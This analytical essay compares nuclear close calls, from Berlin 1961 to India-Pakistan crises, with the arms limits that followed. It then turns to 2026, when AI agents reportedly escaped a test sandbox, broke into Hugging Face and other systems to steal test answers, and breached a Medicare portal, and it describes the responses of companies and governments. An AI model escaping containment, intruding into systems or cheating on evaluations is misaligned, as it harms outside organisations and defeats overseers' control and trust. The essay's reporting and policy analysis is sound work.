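Gorbachev gave two accounts of the economic motive. Before Reykjavik in 1986, he told his colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose a new round of the arms race "because we are at the limit of our capabilities". In 2015 he told Mohr and Schepp that the cost had played a role, but that political and ethical reasons had been decisive. The first account is closer to the events, but he was trying to win over colleagues who might have found an economic argument more persuasive than a moral one. Earlier leaders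 had kept building missiles through years of economic trouble, and Soviet designers thought they could counter SDI for a tenth of what it would cost the Americans. So economic strain made cuts attractive to Gorbachev, who wanted to spend the money on reform, but it did not force him to make them.

Bush credited American strength, claiming in 1992, "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." The buildup does help explain the INF Treaty. The American Pershing missiles that NATO deployed threatened Soviet territory directly, and in the summer of 1986 a group of Soviet military experts proposed giving up the SS-20s to get rid of them. But the buildup had been going on for years by then, and the Soviets had earlier responded by continuing their own. SDI, the part of the buildup that Reagan valued most, delayed the agreement on long-range weapons.

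Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, argues in Boston Review that public protest mattered more than military strength. In the early 1980s, huge crowds across Western Europe demonstrated against the new missiles, and in the United States the Democratic Party backed a campaign to freeze both arsenals. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles that Reagan wanted, and senators expected serious arms talks in return. McFarlane recalled that to get the money "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". American allies facing protests at home also pressed Washington to negotiate.

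The history of the zero option supports Wittner. Perle wrote it, and at least one official involved later said the administration had proposed it so that the talks would fail and the deployments could go ahead. Asking the Soviet Union to scrap 1,100 missiles in return for giving up American ones that did not yet exist seemed a safe way to calm public opinion. When Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles in 1987, the Americans could not easily back out. George Shultz, the secretary of state, thought a reversal "would be political dynamite". Gorbachev also had the public in mind, according to notes from a Politburo meeting in February 1987, where he described his concession as a "response to the state of public opinion around the world".

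Still, the European protests peaked before the missiles arrived and failed to stop their deployment. The movements were also strong because people feared nuclear war, so they were partly another way that fear reached the two governments.

Gorbachev had worked mainly on agriculture and came to nuclear questions late. During a simulated attack, he had to decide whether to retaliate and refused to press the button "even for training purposes". He wanted to reform the Soviet economy and thought a constant struggle to match the United States would make this impossible. Before Reykjavik, without asking the military, he stopped insisting that any deal take British and French weapons into account. He also offered to halve the heavy missiles that most worried Washington.

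Explaining the cuts by Gorbachev's outlook can be circular, but comparing him with his predecessors helps test the explanation. The economic strain, the Pershings, the protests and the nuclear winter studies were all present by the end of 1983. Yuri Andropov and then Konstantin Chernenko led the Soviet Union under these conditions until March 1985 and agreed to no cuts. The comparison is imperfect because both men were old and ill. Their colleagues did want to resume talks, and another leader might eventually have accepted something like the INF Treaty, but the inspections and the cuts in heavy missiles seem much less likely without Gorbachev.

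Some of what looked like new thinking was older. Zubok says the Politburo had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war, although one of Reagan's advisers took the Geneva statement to that effect for a major reversal of Soviet policy. Gorbachev still valued having made the statement jointly. In the American record of their 1988 talks, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *The President's First One-on-One Meeting With General Secretary Gorbachev*, he tells Reagan that it deserved high marks.

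Gorbachev and Reagan both feared nuclear war. Their fear seems to have come mostly from thinking about what the weapons could do and about their own responsibility for using them. Gorbachev recalled that some of his new colleagues came to him "in a state of shock" after they first had to sign nuclear documents. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, had become frightened during a crisis. In the 1980s, crisis mattered less than the fact that two people who already disliked nuclear weapons were in power at the same time.

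### What became of the treaties

The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia immediately followed. Von Hippel writes that the Trump administration was also eager to match China's land-based missiles, which the treaty did not limit.

START I expired in 2009. Its last successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and brought each side down to about 1,700 deployed long-range warheads, or 1,550 under the treaty's counting rules. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

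These treaties did not cover warheads in storage, so the United States kept many of the warheads it removed as a reserve and left room on its missiles to put them back. Von Hippel estimates that it could double its deployed force relatively quickly. In 2023 a commission created by Congress recommended preparing to load some or all of the reserve, because China's growing arsenal gives American planners more targets. Trump has also revived Reagan's plan for a national missile defence, under the name Golden Dome.

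## Why did some close calls lead to limits and others not?

Even serious nuclear scares often changed very little. People who argue that fear produces restraint miss these cases because they usually start with a treaty and look back for the scare that preceded it. They nearly always find one, because the nuclear powers had so many scares. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counts 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 at which American officers had to decide whether their sensors had picked up a threat to North America, though most of these were trivial.

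### Berlin, 1961

In June 1961 Khrushchev threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would have let it control Western access to West Berlin. Kennedy refused to give way and asked Congress for more troops. East Germany closed the border on 13 August and began building the Berlin Wall. On 27 October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at close range at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the city. They pulled back the next day, after Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged private messages.

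Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew that the 1961 Berlin crisis could lead to war, but Khrushchev still turned down a limit on nuclear testing. On 3 September, Kennedy and Macmillan offered him a ban on atmospheric tests that required no inspections, and he rejected it within a week. On 30 October, two days after American and Soviet tanks withdrew from Checkpoint Charlie, the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb.

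Less than two years later, Khrushchev accepted much the same offer from Kennedy and Macmillan. One difference is that in 1961 he was using the danger to make the West give way over Berlin, so he had little reason to reduce it. After Cuba, Khrushchev and Kennedy both wrote of events that neither controlled. But by 1963 Khrushchev had also finished a large series of tests and quarrelled with China, so we can't tell from this comparison how much fear affected his decision. The comparison does show that a known danger and a ready proposal are not enough to produce a limit.

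### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Software that simulated an attack had got into the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

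Brezhnev read about the alarm in the press and wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials took almost three weeks to reply, and then called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the wording of the reply was "gratuitously insulting". The State Department worried that Moscow would use the alarm to turn NATO allies against new American missiles in Europe. The Soviet government answered that it had written out of "profound and natural concern", and neither side proposed a limit.

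More false warnings followed in 1980. On 3 June a faulty 46-cent chip began putting 2s in place of zeros in messages that counted attacking missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, and did so again three days later when NORAD reproduced the fault to find it.

During one of these alarms, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang back to say it was a false alarm. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. Hart and Goldwater's report supports the later date, since it puts the start of the June alarm at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

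The Americans responded with better equipment. NORAD got a separate computer for tests, which it had requested earlier but not received because there was no money for it. It also changed the format of its messages and added a display of what it was sending to other command posts. Nye would call this simple learning. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect another false alert someday, but said the people reading the data would prevent anything irreversible.

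Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had recognized the mistake. Psychologists who study near-misses would expect this conclusion to make officials less worried. The senators' main remaining concern was that stray data might confuse officers during a real attack. That concern was a reason to improve warning systems, and possibly to raise readiness, but not to accept a limit.

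The two governments had also already taken some of the easy steps. They had agreed in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a protocol on emergency messages that they signed in 1976 and apparently kept secret. Taking some missiles off high alert would have been more ambitious and would have made a false warning less dangerous, but both governments thought that readiness protected them from a surprise attack. The limits under consideration became weaker after the first alarm, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 led Carter to set aside SALT II, a treaty on long-range weapons that he had signed in June.

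### Collisions at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. In one well-known case, the American destroyer *Walker* and a Soviet ship collided in the Sea of Japan on 10 May 1967. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) found that historians had misidentified the Soviet ship. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union agreed to them in November 1970.

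Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three reasons for the Soviet change of mind. They think the most important was probably fear that an incident could escalate. In a 1970 exercise, the Soviet navy deployed more than 200 ships, and a collision in such crowded waters could have drawn in other ships nearby. A Soviet interpreter said privately that naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains were mature or skilled enough. Second, each side now had spy ships and aircraft operating near the other's coasts and forces, so both could be harassed. Third, relations had generally improved.

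The second reason may explain why an earlier and deadlier series of incidents led to no agreement. By one account that Redden and Saunders cite, the United States lost more than 200 airmen in encounters with Soviet forces between 1945 and 1960. The Americans did most of the spying then, and the Soviet Union had little to gain from making it safer.

Once talks began, naval officers settled the matter in two nine-day sessions, according to Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes their success to Moscow's accepting general rules of conduct instead of the fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft it had wanted. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. It bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships and shining lights at their bridges, and requires spy ships to keep a safe distance. Complaints go through naval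 attachés, and the two navies meet every year to discuss them. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the agreement does not affect the size or weapons of either navy.

*Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that the number of incidents fell substantially in the first decade of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement. Most of the evidence is the judgement of American naval officials, who had reason to like the agreement. But it also survived serious disputes. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet forces of six violations against one ship in eight days. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) says the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, until a Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the right place to complain. In 1983 Soviet ships harassed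 the Americans searching for the downed Korean airliner, and stopped after the United States protested under the agreement.

Rules are less effective when one side wants encounters to be dangerous. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane off China's coast, and the Chinese pilot died. The two countries had signed an agreement on maritime safety three years earlier, though it was vaguer than the Soviet one. Redden and Saunders argue that China was deliberately making the flights riskier so that the Americans would stop them. Chinese leaders also thought they could manage the risk of escalation. After the collision the two militaries broke off contacts for more than a year. Their governments did not agree on detailed rules for encounters until 2014, and those rules are not binding.

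### India and Pakistan

In the winter of 1986–87 India held a very large army exercise, called Brasstacks, near its border with Pakistan. Pakistan feared an invasion and moved its own forces forward. The two governments negotiated a withdrawal in February 1987, and in December 1988 they signed a pact not to attack each other's nuclear installations. As with the hotline, the idea came before the crisis; the two leaders had agreed on it orally in 1985. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their installations every January since 1992, even in years when they came close to war.

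A 1991 agreement dealt more directly with what had gone wrong in 1987. It requires 15 to 90 days' notice of major exercises and requires warships to stay three nautical miles apart. It is still used as a basis for complaints. Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026) reports that India accused Pakistan of breaching it in September 2026, after a Pakistani ship approached an Indian one at high speed and the two collided.

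India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Their prime ministers met in Lahore in February 1999 and promised, among other things, to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. But Pakistani troops were already crossing the line that divides Kashmir, the region both countries claim, and the two armies fought around Kargil from May to July. Accounts differ on how much Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had known of the operation. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief who had planned it, overthrew Sharif that October.

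In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and the two armies faced each other along the border for most of 2002. The standoff produced no limits at the time. Relations improved after a ceasefire in Kashmir in late 2003, and the two governments returned to the Lahore list. In 2004 they agreed on a hotline between their foreign ministries, adding to an older one between their armies. In 2005 they agreed to give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. By then Musharraf led both the government and the army, so a promise from Pakistan's leader was more credible than it had been in 1999.

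These measures have gaps. The 2005 agreement covers only ballistic missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not publicly admit it for two days. India and Pakistan have also never limited the number of their warheads. India had about 190 in January 2026, ten more than a year before, and may have deployed 12 of them, according to estimates in The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026). Much of India's new work is on missiles that could reach all of China, so India would probably not accept a cap that bound only itself and Pakistan.

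The two most recent crises have not produced even modest new agreements. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India bombed a target inside Pakistan, and Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and returned its pilot two days later. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, four days of air and missile strikes ended in a ceasefire that officers arranged over the army hotline. According to SIPRI, as quoted in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026), this was "an unusually severe military crisis" in which India struck bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles", though both sides tried to avoid escalation.

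Anil Chauhan, who headed India's armed forces in 2025, said in August 2026 that an Indian drone looking for radars might have hit Kirana Hills by accident that year. Khan (2026) explains in *Why Kirana Hills Matters* that the site has a nuclear history and lies close to a major air base. The 1988 pact forbids only deliberate attacks on nuclear installations, so it could not have prevented such an accident. Chauhan also says in The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) that India's plan for any escalation was to make sure it struck last, but if both sides did this, neither could stop first.

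### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases with the limits of 1963 and 1987–91. The Cuban missile crisis has three rows because Kennedy and Khrushchev pursued three different limits after it.

| Close call | Both leaderships knew | Blamed on the situation | Proposal ready | Acceptable verification | Low cost to the competition | Leaders could deliver | Parties | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
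| Berlin 1961 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | 3 | None |
| Cuba 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | 2 | Hotline |
| Cuba 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| Cuba 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Doubtful | 3 | No comprehensive test ban |
| Naval collisions, 1960s | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 |
| False warnings, 1979–80 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Doubtful | 2 | None |
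| Nuclear fears of the 1980s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1986 | No | Yes | 2 | INF Treaty and START I |
| India and Pakistan, 1987 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | Installations pact, 1988 |
| India and Pakistan, 1999 and 2001–02 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | By 2004 | 2 | Hotline and missile-test notices, 2004–05 |
| US-China air collision, 2001 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | 2 | None until 2014 |
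| India and Pakistan, 2019 and 2025 | Yes | No | No | Not tried | Not tried | Unclear | 2 | None |

Many of these entries are debatable. For the 1980s, the danger both leaderships knew about was nuclear war in general, since the Able Archer scare apparently never reached the Politburo. For Berlin, the entries on proposals, verification and cost refer to the offer of an atmospheric test ban. For the false warnings, they refer to lowering alert levels, which neither side proposed. Anyone filling in such a table also knows how each case ended, and may be inclined to see the conditions in the cases that led to a treaty.

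### Monitoring and exposure

The column on verification has the most developed theory behind it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arming is expensive, so two rivals should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. The standard explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. A state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse because inspectors would see too much. A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack it.

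A deal is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the side doing the monitoring would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal.

A simplified version of their model shows how much monitoring the first requirement demands. Suppose a state that cheats has a chance *λ* of completing its new weapons in each period. If it has not finished, the other side catches it with probability *τ*. Cheating costs *k*, and success would leave the cheat better off by *G* than being punished. The deal saves the two sides *S* in total by avoiding an arms race or a war. If payoffs in the next period count as much as payoffs now, a deal can hold when

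[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the most that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. With invented values of *λ* = 0.1, *G* = 60, *S* = 10 and *k* = 1, the inequality becomes 1 + 9*τ* ≥ 5, so monitoring has to catch at least 44 percent of unfinished attempts. If inspectors good enough to do that would also learn enough to make an attack attractive, the second requirement fails.

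In the model, a close call could also help by making the lack of a deal look worse. If each side comes to believe that life without a deal would be 5 points worse than it had thought, while successful cheating looks as good as before, then *S* rises to 20 and *G* to 65, and the monitoring needs to catch only about 19 percent. Fear can partly make up for weak verification, but it doesn't make inspections less revealing.

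In Coe and Vaynman's main model only one side can arm, but they find similar results in an appendix where both can. They test the theory on several pairs of negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. They did not limit aircraft or armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. A proposed freeze on American and Soviet missiles failed in 1964, but a similar one succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos.

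The talks on intermediate-range missiles offer the closest comparison. In the first round, the United States demanded inspections anywhere, at any time, but later realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. In the second round, the Americans designed a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their military was exaggerating the risk of inspections, and the two sides then reached a deal.

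Their example with the worst consequences is Iraq. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons, inspectors had to visit his palaces and question the office that hid weapons programmes. That office also protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He obstructed the inspections that endangered him, and American officials took this as evidence that he had something to hide.

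The theory fits the limits in the table. Each side could monitor the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory, and a captain can see for himself whether another ship is too close. An attack on a nuclear plant would be obvious. A comprehensive test ban, by contrast, needed inspection visits that Khrushchev regarded as spying. Lower alert levels would also have been hard to check, because a missile that is ready to fire looks much like one that is not, and inspecting it closely would expose secrets.

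But the theory does not explain the timing of limits. Atmospheric tests were as easy to detect in 1961 as in 1963, yet Khrushchev rejected a ban on them in between. Better detection by 1965 did not produce a comprehensive ban either. Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single actor that wants to save the cost of arming, and they think domestic opposition is mainly a result of poor monitoring. They underrate people who want the weapons, or the tests, for their own sake. Their account also omits leaders who find danger useful, as Khrushchev did over Berlin.

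*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) argues that we should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) suggests that the Cold War superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance that could have led to war between them. This explanation fits 1963, when Kennedy wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, better than it fits the INF Treaty.

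### Which conditions mattered

Acceptable verification looks necessary for any limit that a side could gain by breaking. Every limit in the table either had it or, like the hotline, did not need it. Leaders who can carry out their promises also look necessary. The Lahore promises of 1999 failed when Pakistan's army was pursuing its own plan, but some of them later succeeded under Musharraf. Kennedy got the Limited Test Ban Treaty through the Senate only after winning over the Joint Chiefs.

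Both leaderships have to know about the danger, but they did in every row of the table, so knowledge cannot explain why the results differ. What they blamed for the danger seems to matter more. Leaders who think that events, machines or inexperienced captains could start a war share a problem with their rivals. Leaders who think that the enemy caused the danger, or who are using the danger themselves, usually want the other side to back down. Whether leaders saw the danger as shared separates the cases fairly well, but it is the hardest condition to judge objectively, because leaders who have decided to make a deal tend to start describing the danger that way.

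Having a proposal ready mostly helps governments act faster. They had discussed the hotline, the test ban and the installations pact before the relevant crises, so they could act within a year or two. Limits that require little sacrifice are easier to accept, but larger sacrifices are possible, since the INF Treaty and START I made both sides give up weapons they valued. All the other successes required little sacrifice, though, and deep cuts had to wait for two unusual leaders. The table provides almost no evidence about the effect of the number of parties, because no case had more than three. Five powers signed the main naval treaty of 1922, so a larger group can agree when monitoring is easy.

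Eleven rows are too few to establish much more than this. Verification was acceptable or unnecessary in eight of them, including all six that ended in a limit. If verification had no effect, the chance of all six falling among those eight would be about 6 percent. But the table has seven conditions, and if each had the same chance of fitting this well by luck, at least one would do so about 35 percent of the time. The rows also aren't independent, since three come from one crisis and three more involve the same pair of South Asian rivals.

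## What have AI developers and governments done after the alarms of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI systems built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, entered other organizations' computers without permission. They did little damage, but the episode helped persuade many people in the industry that the AI race needed to slow down. OpenAI briefly stopped some of its work, its rival Anthropic gave outside evaluators access, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. None of these steps limits how capable either country's AI may become.

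### What the AI agents did

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents running on two of its models had escaped a closed environment where it was testing their cybersecurity skills. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing. The agents also got into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

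Another incident took longer to come out. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A friendly government went at least two months without knowing about the breach, whether because OpenAI was slow to notice it or slow to report it. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

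These incidents were warnings, and neither came close to a catastrophe on the scale threatened in 1962. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. One mistaken order might have started a nuclear war in 1962, but the agents of 2026 would have needed much greater abilities to cause a disaster. They alarmed Amodei because they had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and later systems may be able to do far more harm.

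The Castle Bravo test of 1954 may be a closer nuclear parallel, since it too went out of control and affected outsiders. But stolen test answers are unlikely to frighten voters the way fallout did. Harmless incidents may even reassure people, as they did in the near-miss experiments, unless people see the incidents as disasters that almost happened. Many people at the AI companies seem to have seen the July breach that way.

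### Calls for a slower race

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, perhaps faster than people can understand or control them.

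The signers wrote that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone, which Axios called a classic prisoner's dilemma. But they asked for tools that would make a joint slowdown possible, which suggests they saw the situation as an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if it were confident the others would too. Most of the signers, however, do not decide how fast their companies move.

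In September Amodei went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He was responding partly to the Hugging Face incident, but he also thought AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents more capable than any that then existed could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

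ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described the essay as announcing "a precautionary slowdown", but Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to something narrower. Without waiting for competitors, he promised a team of outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products.

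The rest of Amodei's plan depended on other companies and on governments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate. The United States and other democracies would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger.

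By November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the evaluators had begun work. He now proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and regulate the pace of the most advanced AI. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time. Until it does, or Congress passes such a law, the company can reverse those steps.

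Amodei also rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wanted the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its limits on exports to China. In September he had argued that the United States could join a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead. McNamara had made much the same case for a comprehensive test ban in 1962. Such an argument makes it easier to win support for a limit in Washington, but it also gives the country that is behind a reason to refuse it.

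### OpenAI's pause

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already spoken in favour of pacing. In July he told reporters that he had discussed the need for it with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement. He also said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. In September, around the time of Amodei's essay, he wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." ABC News reported that he was scaling back OpenAI's development that month.

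OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI probably lost little ground by stopping for eleven days, and it did not make the stop depend on what its rivals did. It stopped to fix a specific fault, which Nye would call simple learning. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958–61 was just as informal, but all the main rivals took part.

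### Who should set the pace?

Some critics doubt the companies' motives, and some think companies should not be making these decisions. Dave Karpf, who has written for years about the manifestos of technology executives, makes both objections in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes. He thinks every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any part that got in its way.

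Karpf also criticizes the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law makes them. He argues that evaluators who earn far less than the engineers they work beside may hope to be hired by the company they are checking, and that those who earn as much would probably be funded by the industry's own investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. He also cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, the evaluation group Amodei named as an example.

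This last point is hard to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. Amodei's November proposal would partly answer it, because a law could keep the evaluators in place against a company's wishes. The proposal would not satisfy Karpf, who thinks AI companies should not design their own regulation and wants the government to use its existing powers to hold them liable for harm.

The argument about motives is weaker. Kennedy and Khrushchev also had selfish reasons for wanting the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but it still kept fallout out of the air. If someone proposes a limit for selfish reasons, that is mostly grounds for checking the terms carefully.

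### The September agreement

Washington and Beijing had taken a small step before any of these incidents. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Erica Lonergan, a scholar of international security, recalls in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The statement probably did not require either government to change its plans, and it gave neither a way to check on the other.

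In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to discuss the proposal. Bessent said he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

On 25 and 26 September, the two governments announced that they had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and had agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. In *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House called AI "super intelligence" (SI), the name Trump prefers, and said that China had agreed to use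 the new name, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

Neither government explained how serious an incident would have to be, or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. At the same summit, the two governments promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That memorandum may resemble the Cold War hotline more than the AI incident channel does, since it concerns forces that the two governments command directly.

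Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rebuffed recent calls from American technology companies to slow down AI development. Trump had told reporters earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Their meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which he called one of the main achievements of the trip.

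In the interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He also described the understanding more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The narrower version might still let a drone choose its own targets once an operation had started.

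The official Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military understanding. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Perhaps the two men agreed on something this general and Bessent described it in military terms. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

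It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November. The White House had promised the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese government had promised it "in" November. On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). But neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's published remarks after the trip mention a session of the dialogue. The two governments may be counting the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

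The competition continued that week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run AI. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models, and that the best defence against these models was for American companies to stay ahead. He insisted that this had "nothing to do" with the understanding on military decisions.

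On the day he met Xi, Trump told leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then promised to block regulation that would stifle it. Reports differ on which regulation he meant. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), an Indian agency report, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish state agency report, says he opposed "globalist" regulation. If the Turkish version is right, he ruled out international rules but left room for American ones. Under either version, a treaty limiting AI is unlikely while he is president.

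### How these steps compare with 1963

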